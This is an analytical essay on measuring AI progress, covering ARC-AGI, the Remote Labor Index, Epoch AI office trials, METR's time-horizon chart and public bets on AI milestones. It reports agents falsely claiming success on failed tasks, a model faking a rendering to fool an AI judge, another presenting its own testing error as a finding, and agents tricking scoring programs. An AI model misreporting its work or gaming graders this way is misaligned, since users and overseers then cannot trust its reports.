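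Moving the goalposts means changing what counts as success for a claim after seeing the result. The timing mostly suggests that the foundation did not do this. It previewed ARC-AGI-3 in July 2025, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), long before models had mastered ARC-AGI-2. It also wrote that beating the new version would require matching human efficiency on unfamiliar private environments. When Astra reached that level with the adapter, the foundation reported that it had surpassed the human baseline.

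OpenAI treated Astra's 99.9% as a sign that the era of AGI had begun, as Constantin describes, and the foundation declined to make that claim. Its decision is consistent with its definition of AGI, which covers any skill a human can learn, whereas the games test only exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning in small grids. But if 0.5% in March was evidence that models were far from human adaptability, 99.9% in September must be evidence that they had come much closer. Someone who cited the March score and then dismissed the September one as a trick of the harness would be changing their standard of evidence.

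Focusing on the residual gap can hide progress, because a test designed around what models still can't do will almost always begin with a very low score, as Humanity's Last Exam did. A reader who looked only at the launch scores of the three ARC-AGI versions would see models near zero in 2020, 2025 and 2026 and conclude that nothing had changed. The series' name also encourages people to treat each score as a distance from AGI. After o3's result, *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked whether the model had shown intelligence or the test was poorly suited to measuring it, and proposed a different benchmark. Unless researchers agree on whether a test measures intelligence before a model passes it, they can always attribute the pass to a flaw in the test.

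The definition does imply a finishing line, however. The gap closes when nobody can build a test that ordinary people pass and the best models fail, and such tests have become harder to build. Language models failed for years on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles that take people 30 seconds. ARC-AGI-2 needed puzzles that take about five minutes. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation set up its own game studio and tested people three days a week, and the games lasted a little over five months against a model that could keep its reasoning. The drop from years to months is probably due partly to more deliberate training on the format, so it overstates the growth in general ability.

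ARC-AGI-4 could differ from the earlier versions if it requires inventions that most people could not produce. The foundation's case against the models has always depended on tasks that untrained people find easy. A test that models and ordinary people both fail might still be useful for comparing AI with exceptional scientists, but it would no longer measure the gap that Chollet defined.

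## Failures that last: long and untidy work

The critics' strongest current evidence comes from ordinary paid work. Even the best models of 2026 usually fail at jobs such as making an animated advertisement, where the client supplies a short brief and perhaps a voice recording, and the result has to satisfy a person. An ARC-AGI puzzle, by contrast, contains everything the solver needs, and a program can check the answer.

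### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 240 projects drawn from real jobs, most of which freelancers had already completed. The projects range from architecture and product design to audio editing and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some had taken more than 100 hours. AI agents received the professional's brief and input files and had to deliver finished work.

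Three evaluators compared each AI deliverable with the professional's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work was accepted. The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because two evaluators who each rejected 97% of the work at random would also agree about 94% of the time. However, many of the failures were too blatant for this to matter much.

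In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects, or six out of 240. GPT-5 completed 1.7%. About 46% of the deliverables were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete, and 18% had corrupted or unusable files; some had more than one of these problems. Agents delivered eight-second videos when the brief asked for eight minutes, and drew houses whose appearance changed from one view to the next. They did better at sound effects, logos, written reports and code for interactive charts.

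The United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* reported that AI agents "fail at 97% of real remote work tasks". The figure was right for Mazeika and colleagues' 240 projects but not for remote work in general. Models are relatively good at software, but the researchers left out back-end programming because their evaluators could not easily inspect it. They also left out jobs that involve teamwork or talking to clients, where agents might do worse.

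By July 2026 the best score was 15.8%, from Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3%, and the previous leader, Opus 4.6, had scored 4.17%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives a provisional 16.1% for Fable 5, based on 218 of the projects. In *Import AI 464*, Clark (2026) called the rise to that figure a significant improvement. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes Fable, but his description is fair. With 240 projects, the 95% interval is about 1% to 5% for the first score and 12% to 21% for the latest.

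Enthusiasts can still describe this change as a roughly sixfold rise in the success rate, while critics can describe it as a drop of about a seventh in the failure rate, from 97.5% to 84.2%.

Some of the improvement probably came from the harness. The Center for AI Safety now gives agents a desktop with over 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticises the work, and the first revises it until the critic approves it or the budget runs out. The Center found that this loop improved results, but published no scores for the 2025 models in the new harness. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both ran in the new harness, however, and Fable did nearly twice as well. Fable's budget was three times as large, at $150 per project, partly because its tokens cost more.

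The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. It tuned the judge to match people's verdicts on older models' work, 3.3% of which they had accepted. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables, while people accepted 6.25%. In a bathroom renovation project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude, untextured 3D model and used an image generator to fake a photorealistic rendering of it. A judge would miss this unless it opened the 3D file. Benchmarks that rely on AI graders may therefore overstate recent progress on this kind of work, even if they rank the models correctly.

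### Epoch AI tests models on its own work

A high score on the Remote Labor Index would not mean that AI could do a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the index's projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, whereas much of an employee's job is working out what needs doing.

Epoch AI has since tested models on tasks from its own office. In the October 2026 round, six models tried 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee, and one attempt without help.

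Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place. On average, they met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI would set for an employee, and a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models.

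The next round, in November, had the same overall result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data center.

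A model can easily meet an average of 82% of each task's requirements without finishing any task. If a task has 20 requirements and the model meets each one 82% of the time, independently, it meets all 20 only about 2% of the time. At 95% per requirement it would finish 36% of such tasks, and at 99% it would finish 82%. Real requirements are not independent, but the arithmetic suggests that partial scores can rise for a long time before much of the work becomes usable.

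The pattern is similar on AA-Briefcase, an office benchmark that buries the relevant facts in thousands of emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Fable 5 had the highest partial score in June 2026 but met every requirement on only 3% of the 91 tasks. Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable results. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that required combining several documents, which makes their mistakes harder to catch.

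The choice of tasks also affects Epoch AI's result. Before the October test, Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Removing solved tasks is sensible in a test of what remains difficult, but if the organisers keep doing it, "no model met the standard on any task" could remain true while AI takes over more of the office's work.

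OpenAI's own tests rank the two leading models in the opposite order. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task. The comparison is imperfect because Fable's score leaves out nine of the 122 tasks. OpenAI also reports that Astra scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor on this benchmark, while its average in Epoch AI's tests was unchanged.

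*Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review of GPT-6.2 Astra, suggests one possible reason. It describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that is very good at producing work that AI graders rate highly. Such a model would do best on tasks with detailed instructions. Epoch AI's tasks leave more unstated, and people grade them.

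### Programmers with and without AI

In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks randomly assigned to allow AI than on tasks where it was not allowed. The effect had probably reversed by early 2026. In its report for December 2025 to February 2026, METR wrote that its new data suggest a material speed-up from more recent models. But it no longer trusts this kind of trial to measure the size of the effect. Some programmers declined to take part or withheld certain tasks because they expected AI to speed up that work and did not want to risk having to do it without AI.

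Suppose every task takes two hours without AI, and AI cuts half of the tasks to one hour and leaves the rest unchanged. AI then saves 25% of the total time. If programmers keep half of the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the trial will measure a saving of only about 17%. For this reason, METR thinks the true speed-up was larger than the raw data indicate.

The other difficulty is that many programmers now run several agents at once. Someone who starts three tasks at nine and finishes them all at noon has spent three hours on each by the clock, but only one hour of work per task. A trial that times each task separately would miss most of that gain. Critics who still cite the 19% slowdown as a fact about AI today are relying on evidence that is nearly two years old.

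### Nine minutes at Google

The technologist Ramez Naam makes the most direct attack on the benchmark trends in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, a November 2026 article that compares them with data OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. He calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam's OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he adjusted for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

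Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 times as long for Google (about six hours) and 33 times as long for OpenAI (about nine hours). Naam gets them by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR's time horizons, using a rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five points. The estimates are therefore less direct than the office data, and an error in the rule would change the ratios.

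Part of the gap arises because METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist can be up to ten times faster. If the companies' data reflect specialists' times and the full factor of ten applies, the remaining gaps are about fourfold at Google and threefold at OpenAI, or roughly two doublings. Naam mentions this explanation but says the gaps are much larger than tenfold.

The 80% threshold does not explain the gap by itself, since Naam uses it on both sides. It does make the result very sensitive to failures that have nothing to do with length. Suppose a model's success rate on tasks of length t is

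1 / (1 + t/h),

where h is the length at which it succeeds half the time. If h is 20 hours, the model reaches 80% on tasks of 5 hours. Now suppose that in an office another 15% of attempts fail for reasons such as a vague request or a missing file. The 50% length falls only to 14 hours, but the 80% length drops to 1 hour and 15 minutes. If such failures affected more than 20% of attempts, the model would not reach 80% at any length.

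A modest rate of office mishaps could thus account for another factor of four, although Naam's adjustment should already remove some of that effect from the OpenAI figure. Critics can answer that a good employee would ask about a vague request instead of guessing. Missing context also can't fully explain poor work, because the models in Epoch AI's test had about as much context as a new employee and still fell short.

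Task length may also be the wrong measure for mixed work. The Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as tasks took professionals longer. Models could not do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to finish some coding and digital art projects that would take a person hours. This is a problem for extending METR's chart to the whole economy. It also weakens Naam's figures, because the length at which success reaches 80% depends heavily on which tasks staff hand over.

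Naam's claim about growth matters more for forecasts than the size of the gap. If real work always lagged by a factor of 33, it would reach any given benchmark level five doublings later. But he finds that the 80% length at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extension of METR's trend implies. It also fell further behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of extremely fast AI progress. Its authors had warned that real work might lag behind benchmark times, as Naam acknowledges, and have since revised their forecasts.

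Four months is a short period, and the tasks may have changed during it. As models improve, staff are likely to give them harder and vaguer jobs, so the success rate at a given task length would rise more slowly than the models' ability. Repeating a fixed set of office tasks with each new model would separate changes in ability from changes in the tasks. Naam's data are good evidence that benchmark horizons do not describe everyday reliability, and weaker evidence that progress has slowed. His doubts about automating AI research have some independent support. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, concludes that it cannot, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

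### Invented facts and false reports of success

Critics have complained about fluent falsehoods since at least 2020, when Marcus and Davis called GPT-3 a "bloviator". Now the most troublesome falsehoods are often about the model's own work. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes tests in which agents carry out office procedures across several apps, such as updating records and sending messages, and a program checks the final state. In one analysis of failed tasks, the agent reported that it had finished the job in 72% of failures by Anthropic's Opus, 84% by GPT-5.4 and 91% by Google's Gemini.

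These percentages are shares of failures, not of all tasks, so they can rise even as false reports become rarer. An agent that fails 40% of its tasks and hides 70% of those failures gives a false report on 28% of all tasks. An agent that fails 10% and hides 90% of those failures gives one on only 9%. The second agent is much safer to use, although someone who looked only at its failures would think it less honest. Zapier, which sells automation software, ran the benchmark itself, but a program checked whether each job was done, so the false reports are not a matter of opinion.

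The reasoning models in the March 2025 olympiad test also consistently claimed success when their proofs were wrong. The two tests are too different to show a trend, but false claims of success evidently persisted through a year of rapid progress. The Center for AI Safety noticed that agents working on freelance projects were similarly optimistic about their work, so it added a separate critic.

OpenAI has published a recent figure for factual errors in ordinary analysis. On a benchmark of questions about real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK, so it got at least one attempt wrong on the other 37.5%. If every question were equally hard, this would correspond to about 91% accuracy per attempt. The figure combines invented facts with misreadings, but the distinction matters little to someone who has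 to check every number.

Some graders now penalise invention heavily. On a legal benchmark in the same set of results, one made-up citation reduces a submission's main score to zero. OpenAI reports that Astra passes more than twice as often as Fable 5.2 on this benchmark, but the pass rate doesn't measure how many failures involved invented sources.

### Falling slowly or not at all

A low score at one date can't distinguish a slow improvement from none. For that, a reader needs the same measure at two dates.

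| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index, best agent | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index, OpenAI | 1.7% (GPT-5) | 6.3% (GPT-5.5) |
| Remote Labor Index, Google | 0.8% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 1.25% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Epoch AI's office tasks, best average | 65% (October 2026) | 82% (November 2026) |
| Epoch AI's office tasks, OpenAI's best average | 65% (October 2026) | 65% (November 2026) |
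| Epoch AI's office tasks done to employee standard | none (October 2026) | none (November 2026) |
| Programmers' time per task with AI | 19% longer (early 2025) | shorter, by an uncertain amount (early 2026) |
| Wins at the video game Slay the Spire, base difficulty | few (spring 2026) | over 90% (October 2026) |

The flat results all have narrow explanations. Google's two scores differ by one project out of 240, so they are compatible with no progress, but they cover only one company. Epoch AI's two rounds were only a month apart, and the best average rose by 17 points, assuming the rounds were equally hard. The count of finished tasks stayed at zero because it includes only complete successes. None of these comparisons shows the best available model stuck at the same partial score for long.

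The fastest improvement came in a game that requires long stretches of play but has fixed rules and a clear win condition. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at base difficulty and 17% at the hardest setting, where top human players win an estimated 85%. Length alone evidently does not explain the low scores for freelance and office work.

Gradual improvement also fits the largest body of evidence. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 text-based tasks. They found that AI mostly improves gradually across many tasks at once, with few sudden jumps on particular ones. They chose tasks that a language model could plausibly do, so their study provides little evidence about work that depends on drawings, software or other people.

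People still cite old scores even where newer ones exist. In November 2026 a reader commenting on the article by Hong and colleagues gave 2.5% as the best result on the Remote Labor Index, four months after Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. Most work has no score at all. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that 29 benchmarks cover 924 of the 18,797 tasks in a standard list of American occupations, or about 5%. Mercor sells data to AI developers, so it has an interest in finding gaps, and many of the uncovered tasks are physical. But if some failures in office work are not becoming any less frequent, they could easily be among the tasks that nobody has measured twice.

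## Failures bet on in advance

When two people bet on whether AI models will still fail at a task, someone has to test that task again on an agreed date. Both sides choose the task before they know the result, so the critic can't later swap it for a harder one and the enthusiast can't drop it.

### Five pictures

In June 2022 Scott Alexander complained that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 muddled instructions about how objects relate. When he requested a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid to the right, it drew most of the shapes and colours but arranged them wrongly. Researchers call the missing skill compositionality. Alexander expected models to gain it after "a few months of future research". A commenter, Vitor, replied that the errors showed the lack of an internal model of the world, and that truly fixing them might be as hard as building human-level AI.

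They bet $100 on five prompts, which Alexander lists in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*:

- a woman in a library, drawn as stained glass, with a raven that sits on her shoulder and holds a key in its mouth
- a factory scene in oils, where a man looks at a cat in a top hat
- digital art of a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick
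- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

On 1 June 2025 they would give each prompt to the best available model ten times. A prompt passed if at least one of the ten images was right in every detail, and Alexander needed three passes to win. If they disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would decide.

These terms were lenient. A model that got nine images in ten wrong would still pass each prompt about 65% of the time, so it would have a 77% chance of passing at least three of the five prompts and winning the bet.

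Alexander claimed to have won the bet after three months, judging that Google's Imagen had managed the cat, the llama and the basketball. Imagen refused to draw people, so he had replaced them with robots, and he accepted a robot in a little hat as a farmer. Surge AI, a company that employs people to evaluate AI output, showed the images to ten of its raters. Nine accepted the best cat picture. The raters split evenly on the llama, whose bell looked more like a globe on its rump, and none accepted the robot as a farmer.

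Surge AI also had people describe the pictures without seeing the prompts. Nobody mentioned lipstick on the fox or a bell on the llama's tail. This is a good check because someone who knows what a picture should contain tends to find it there. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 | Alexander |
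| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander and Gwern |

Success rates varied widely among the prompts that counted as passes. In Surge AI's second test, DALL-E 3 drew the cat correctly in nine images out of ten and the farmer in only two, but each counted as one pass. Some forecasters had expected a better result from that test. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a community forecast of 90% for a question that resolved as No.

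Alexander reports in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that GPT-4o passed all five prompts on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and was willing to call the basketball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Vitor's forecast was clearly wrong. So was Alexander's original one, because the fix took two and a half to three years instead of a few months.

Marcus (2022) had disputed the early claim, and one of its readers suggested a reason for the first improvement. DALL-E 2 had learned to match captions with pictures, which can usually be done without knowing the order of the words. Imagen used a language model trained on ordinary text, where word order matters more. This explanation fits Alexander's guess that a better language model would fix most of the errors.

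GPT-4o still failed when Alexander combined most of the difficulties in one picture of a fox in lipstick holding a red basketball and reading a newspaper while a raven with a key sat on its shoulder. The bet therefore settled whether models would handle a few such relations by 2025, but it could not settle whether models understand them. Alexander considers understanding a matter of degree, while Vitor had treated it as a difference in kind.

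### The offers to Musk

At the end of May 2022, Elon Musk wrote that he expected AGI by 2029. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it. He and Davis had predicted that AI would not be able to do five things in 2029: follow a film, reliably answer questions about a novel, cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description, and turn any published mathematical proof into a form a computer can check. Musk would win if AI managed three. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) report in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* that other experts raised the stake to $500,000 within days, but Musk did not respond.

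In June 2024 Marcus added the condition that a single system must do all three, and labelled it a later clarification. The condition is sensible for a test of general intelligence, but it makes the bet harder for the other side to win. If the bet had been accepted, both sides would have had to agree to the condition.

Musk may have turned down a good bet. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave a 96% chance, on a related question, that AI would do at least three of the five tasks before 2030.

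### Ten tasks for the end of 2027

Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI policy head, did accept a bet. He and Marcus published the terms on 30 December 2024 in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which lists ten tasks, none of which needs a robot. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage picks. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus picks.

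At those odds, Brundage would normally need to be at least 91% sure of winning, since 2,000p equals 20,000(1 − p) when p is 10/11. But both men promised to donate their amounts whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. The Metaculus forecasters gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning.

A panel acceptable to both sides will judge the bet. It can allow some tailoring to each task, but not ten completely separate systems. The suggested limit is about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task.

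Marcus (2026) wrote on 2 September, in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, that the number solved "still looks to be approximately zero", but he did not go through the list.

**Films.** The AI has to watch a new mainstream film, follow the plot twists, know when to laugh, explain the characters' motives and summarise the story without spoiling it or making things up. Models can already answer questions about videos, but no public test seems to compare them with ordinary viewers on unreleased films. Knowing when to laugh is also hard to score, because people in the same cinema don't all laugh at the same moments.

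The novel task looks easier, because models work best with text and the leading ones can take in a whole novel at once. Metaculus forecasters gave a 99% chance that AI would manage a similar task before 2030. That is only a forecast, and "reliably" has no numerical threshold. Many people who have just finished a long novel would get some details wrong.

**Biographies and obituaries** must match the length and quality of *New York Times* obituaries and contain no obvious hallucinations. A single unchecked draft would still be risky, because even GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes makes factual mistakes when it works from real documents. But the cost limit would allow other models to check every sentence against its source many times. If the ten person-weeks may also include human fact-checking, the task becomes easy and success would prove little.

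**Video games.** The AI must master the basics of "almost any new video game" within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it. Marcus was unlucky with his timing, because ARC Prize announced the next day that GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on unfamiliar puzzle games when it could keep its reasoning between moves. This is very strong evidence that AI can solve original puzzles in a new game. Whether it can learn almost any game that quickly is less certain, because the games tested were small, turn-based grids, and many commercial games require quick reactions in a three-dimensional world.

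**Legal briefs** must be cogent and persuasive and cite no invented cases. A program can check whether a case exists, so a good harness should remove most invented ones. Checking whether a case supports the argument is harder. Human lawyers have filed briefs with bad citations too. The terms do not specify how many briefs in a row the AI must get right.

**Code.** There is plenty of evidence that AI can write a lot of code. In *AI #149*, Mowshowitz quotes Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, as saying that he added 40,000 lines in thirty days, all written by the AI. But Cherny is an expert, the lines came in 259 separate changes, and he did not say they were free of bugs. Few professional teams would pass this test either. With an average of one bug per 1,000 lines, the chance that a 10,000-line program has none is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. An advocate for Brundage could point to the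 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, since a Lean proof is technically a program that the computer has checked against its specification. Marcus would surely object that he meant ordinary software.

**Books and screenplays.** AI must write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, and Oscar-calibre screenplays, with little or no human involvement. Marcus has good grounds to expect failure on these two tasks. In *AI #190*, an October 2026 newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz still said that AI writing needed work. A blind reading by former prize jurors could settle both tasks, but the terms do not require one, and judges who know that a machine wrote the text may mark it down.

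**Scientific discoveries.** The discoveries must be "paradigm-shifting" and "Nobel-caliber", with little or no human involvement. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI #189*, OpenAI's October release contained solutions to 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. Nearly all of them needed only one prompt, so they meet the condition on human involvement better than the Riemann proof, which was a collaboration. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but results like these would clearly meet that standard if people had found them. Marcus could more easily dispute that they are "paradigm-shifting", because solving an old problem can be extremely hard and still not change how anyone thinks about the subject.

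**Proofs.** The AI originally had to convert arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, Marcus and Brundage relaxed this to 20 papers from different areas that rely mainly on results already in formal libraries. The AI has to convert all 20. Models now write enormous Lean proofs, so they have the basic ability. But most of the famous examples are proofs that the models found themselves, and fewer than half of OpenAI's main October results had a Lean version at first.

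A perfect score is also a severe requirement, because even a model that rarely fails on a single paper will often fail on at least one of 20. A market on Manifold, a prediction site, uses Marcus's 2022 wording but requires success on only 75% of the proofs posted in the mathematics sections of a large preprint server. In May 2026 its traders put the chance of success by the end of 2029 at 83%. A model that just met the 75% standard would pass the 20-paper test about 0.3% of the time. A published proof may also turn out to be wrong, in which case a good model ought to fail.

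Marcus's count of zero is correct if "solved" means that AI has passed under the terms of the bet, since the judges have not yet ruled on anything. As an estimate of what AI can do, zero was low in September and is hard to defend in December. Game puzzles and proof conversion look mostly done, and whether the discovery task counts as solved depends largely on whether the judges accept mathematics. Several of the easier-sounding tasks may remain open only because no one has run the test.

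That still does not make Brundage the favourite. He can lose at most two of the ten tasks. If those are the books and the screenplays, the other eight must all pass, including bug-free code. Even if each of the eight had an independent 90% chance of passing, he would win only 43% of the time.

### Forecasts that came too early

Optimists have a poor record of predicting dates. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". Marcus offered to bet $1 million against this, and an investor, Damion Hankejh, raised the offer to $10 million, as Marcus describes in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. Marcus wrote a few days later that Musk had not responded to this offer either.

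*2025 in AI predictions*, a review of forecasts tied to specific dates, graded Musk's forecast "mostly false" and added that AI's uneven abilities make it difficult to evaluate. By Marcus's reading, the forecast was simply false, because a single intellectual task that the best people still did better than AI would refute it, and at the end of 2025 there were many such tasks.

On 31 August 2026 Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, which is also Brundage's deadline. Musk's longer-term forecast has also moved. According to Garcia (2026), in *Elon Musk on AI*, he thought in April 2024 that AI would exceed all humans combined in five years, and in July 2026 he again said about five years, which pushed the date back by 27 months. Tangermann, in *Elon Musk Haters Have Found a Hilariously Easy Way to Make Money*, describes a trader who had made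 over $36,000 by betting against Musk's promises on AI and other subjects.

The same review also covers two precise predictions that failed. Aidan McLaughlin, who posts as Aidan McLau, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, although a later OpenAI system solved one in September 2026. A forecaster who says 60% should be wrong two times in five, so one miss counts only slightly against him. The programmer Victor Taelin took a bigger risk by offering to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that proves theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he does, and his company did not have one by that date.

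People who expected slow progress have lost too. Matthew Barnett and a colleague offered to bet at even odds that at most one of several milestones, such as a score above 80% on every subject in MMLU, would occur by 1 January 2026. Traders on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* later gave them an 8% chance of winning.

### Writing a test that can be settled

A bet is informative only if the two sides expect different results. The researcher Paul Christiano had put the chance of an AI winning gold at the mathematics olympiad by the end of 2025 at less than 8%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky had put it at more than 16%. AI did win gold, which favoured Yudkowsky's view by a factor of at least two, so someone who had considered the two views equally likely should have moved to about 67% for Yudkowsky's. The result also counted against both forecasters, because both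 had thought it improbable.

Traders also disagreed about the terms of that forecast. On Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, they debated whether a new model could qualify on the previous year's problems, although the rules required a system built before the contest. Fixed wording does not prevent such disputes, but it keeps them narrow. The dispute over Imagen was about whether one object was a bell and one robot a farmer, while a dispute over whether DALL-E 2 "understands" a sentence could not have been that specific.

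Surge AI's raters show why someone other than a bettor should judge a bet. Brundage's panel will also be independent, but it has so much discretion that the choice of members could affect the outcome more than what AI does in 2027.

The success rate matters just as much. Some forecasts in Khoja's *AI and Its Consequences* specify one. One forecast describes a moderation system that misses under 1% of blatant violations. Another uses an outside evaluator, METR, and a 50% success rate on software tasks that would take a person at least eight hours. Khoja's forecast about "AA-quality video games" is much more open to argument than these.

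When a bet sets a very high pass mark, the result can also depend more on the quality of the questions than on the model's ability. Epoch AI's review of forecasts for 2025 covered a benchmark on which models scored roughly 80%, lower than forecasters had expected. Epoch AI estimated that 5–10% of the questions were probably flawed. If so, nobody could have fairly won a bet that a model would score 100%.

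The Marcus and Brundage list is weakest on the human baseline. For the film task, the organisers could take 20 films on the day of release, have someone who has seen each film write ten questions about it, and put the same questions to the AI and to 20 adults who have watched the film once. Graders would mark the answers without knowing which were the AI's, and the AI would pass if it scored at least as well as the median adult. For the code task, reviewers could count the serious bugs in the AI's program and in one of the same length by a professional team. Keeping the questions secret would also prevent an AI from being trained on them, which was possible with Alexander's five prompts because they had been public for three years by the time GPT-4o drew them.

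## METR's chart of task length

When critics cite a failure example, defenders often answer with a chart made by METR, a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California. The chart plots each model's release date against its time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which METR published in March 2025, introduced the measure. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, researchers and Wall Street investors study the chart for signs that the AI boom is speeding up or tapering off, and AI companies compete for the highest score.

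### From timed people to a curve

METR starts with a set of tasks. The version it adopted in January 2026 has 228, of which 66 are single steps that take people at most 30 seconds, 157 take from about a minute to 30 hours, and five are AI research problems that take a working day or more. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and every task comes with a program that checks whether a solution passes.

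METR then pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and times them, giving them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. It typically collects about four attempts per task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task length is two hours, the square root of 1 × 4. Nguyen and Fithian note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that METR has no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate for those.

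Next, the model attempts each task six to eight times in a harness that gives it tools. Staff look for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program, and then fit a curve to the passes and failures. The formula that METR (2026) gives for this curve simplifies to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With time on a logarithmic scale, the curve is S-shaped. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most probable. When t equals h, p is 50%. The length for any other success rate is

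t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β),

which for 80% is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two figures imply a β of about 0.58 and determine the rest of the curve.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success of Opus 4.5 |
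|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 24 hours | 28% |

### What the chart does with failures

On this curve, Opus 4.5 fails more than a quarter of one-hour tasks and about one in 28 one-minute tasks. Even so, its 50% horizon was the highest METR had measured. The curve predicts that the model will sometimes fail at short tasks, so a screenshot of a single failure can't contradict it.

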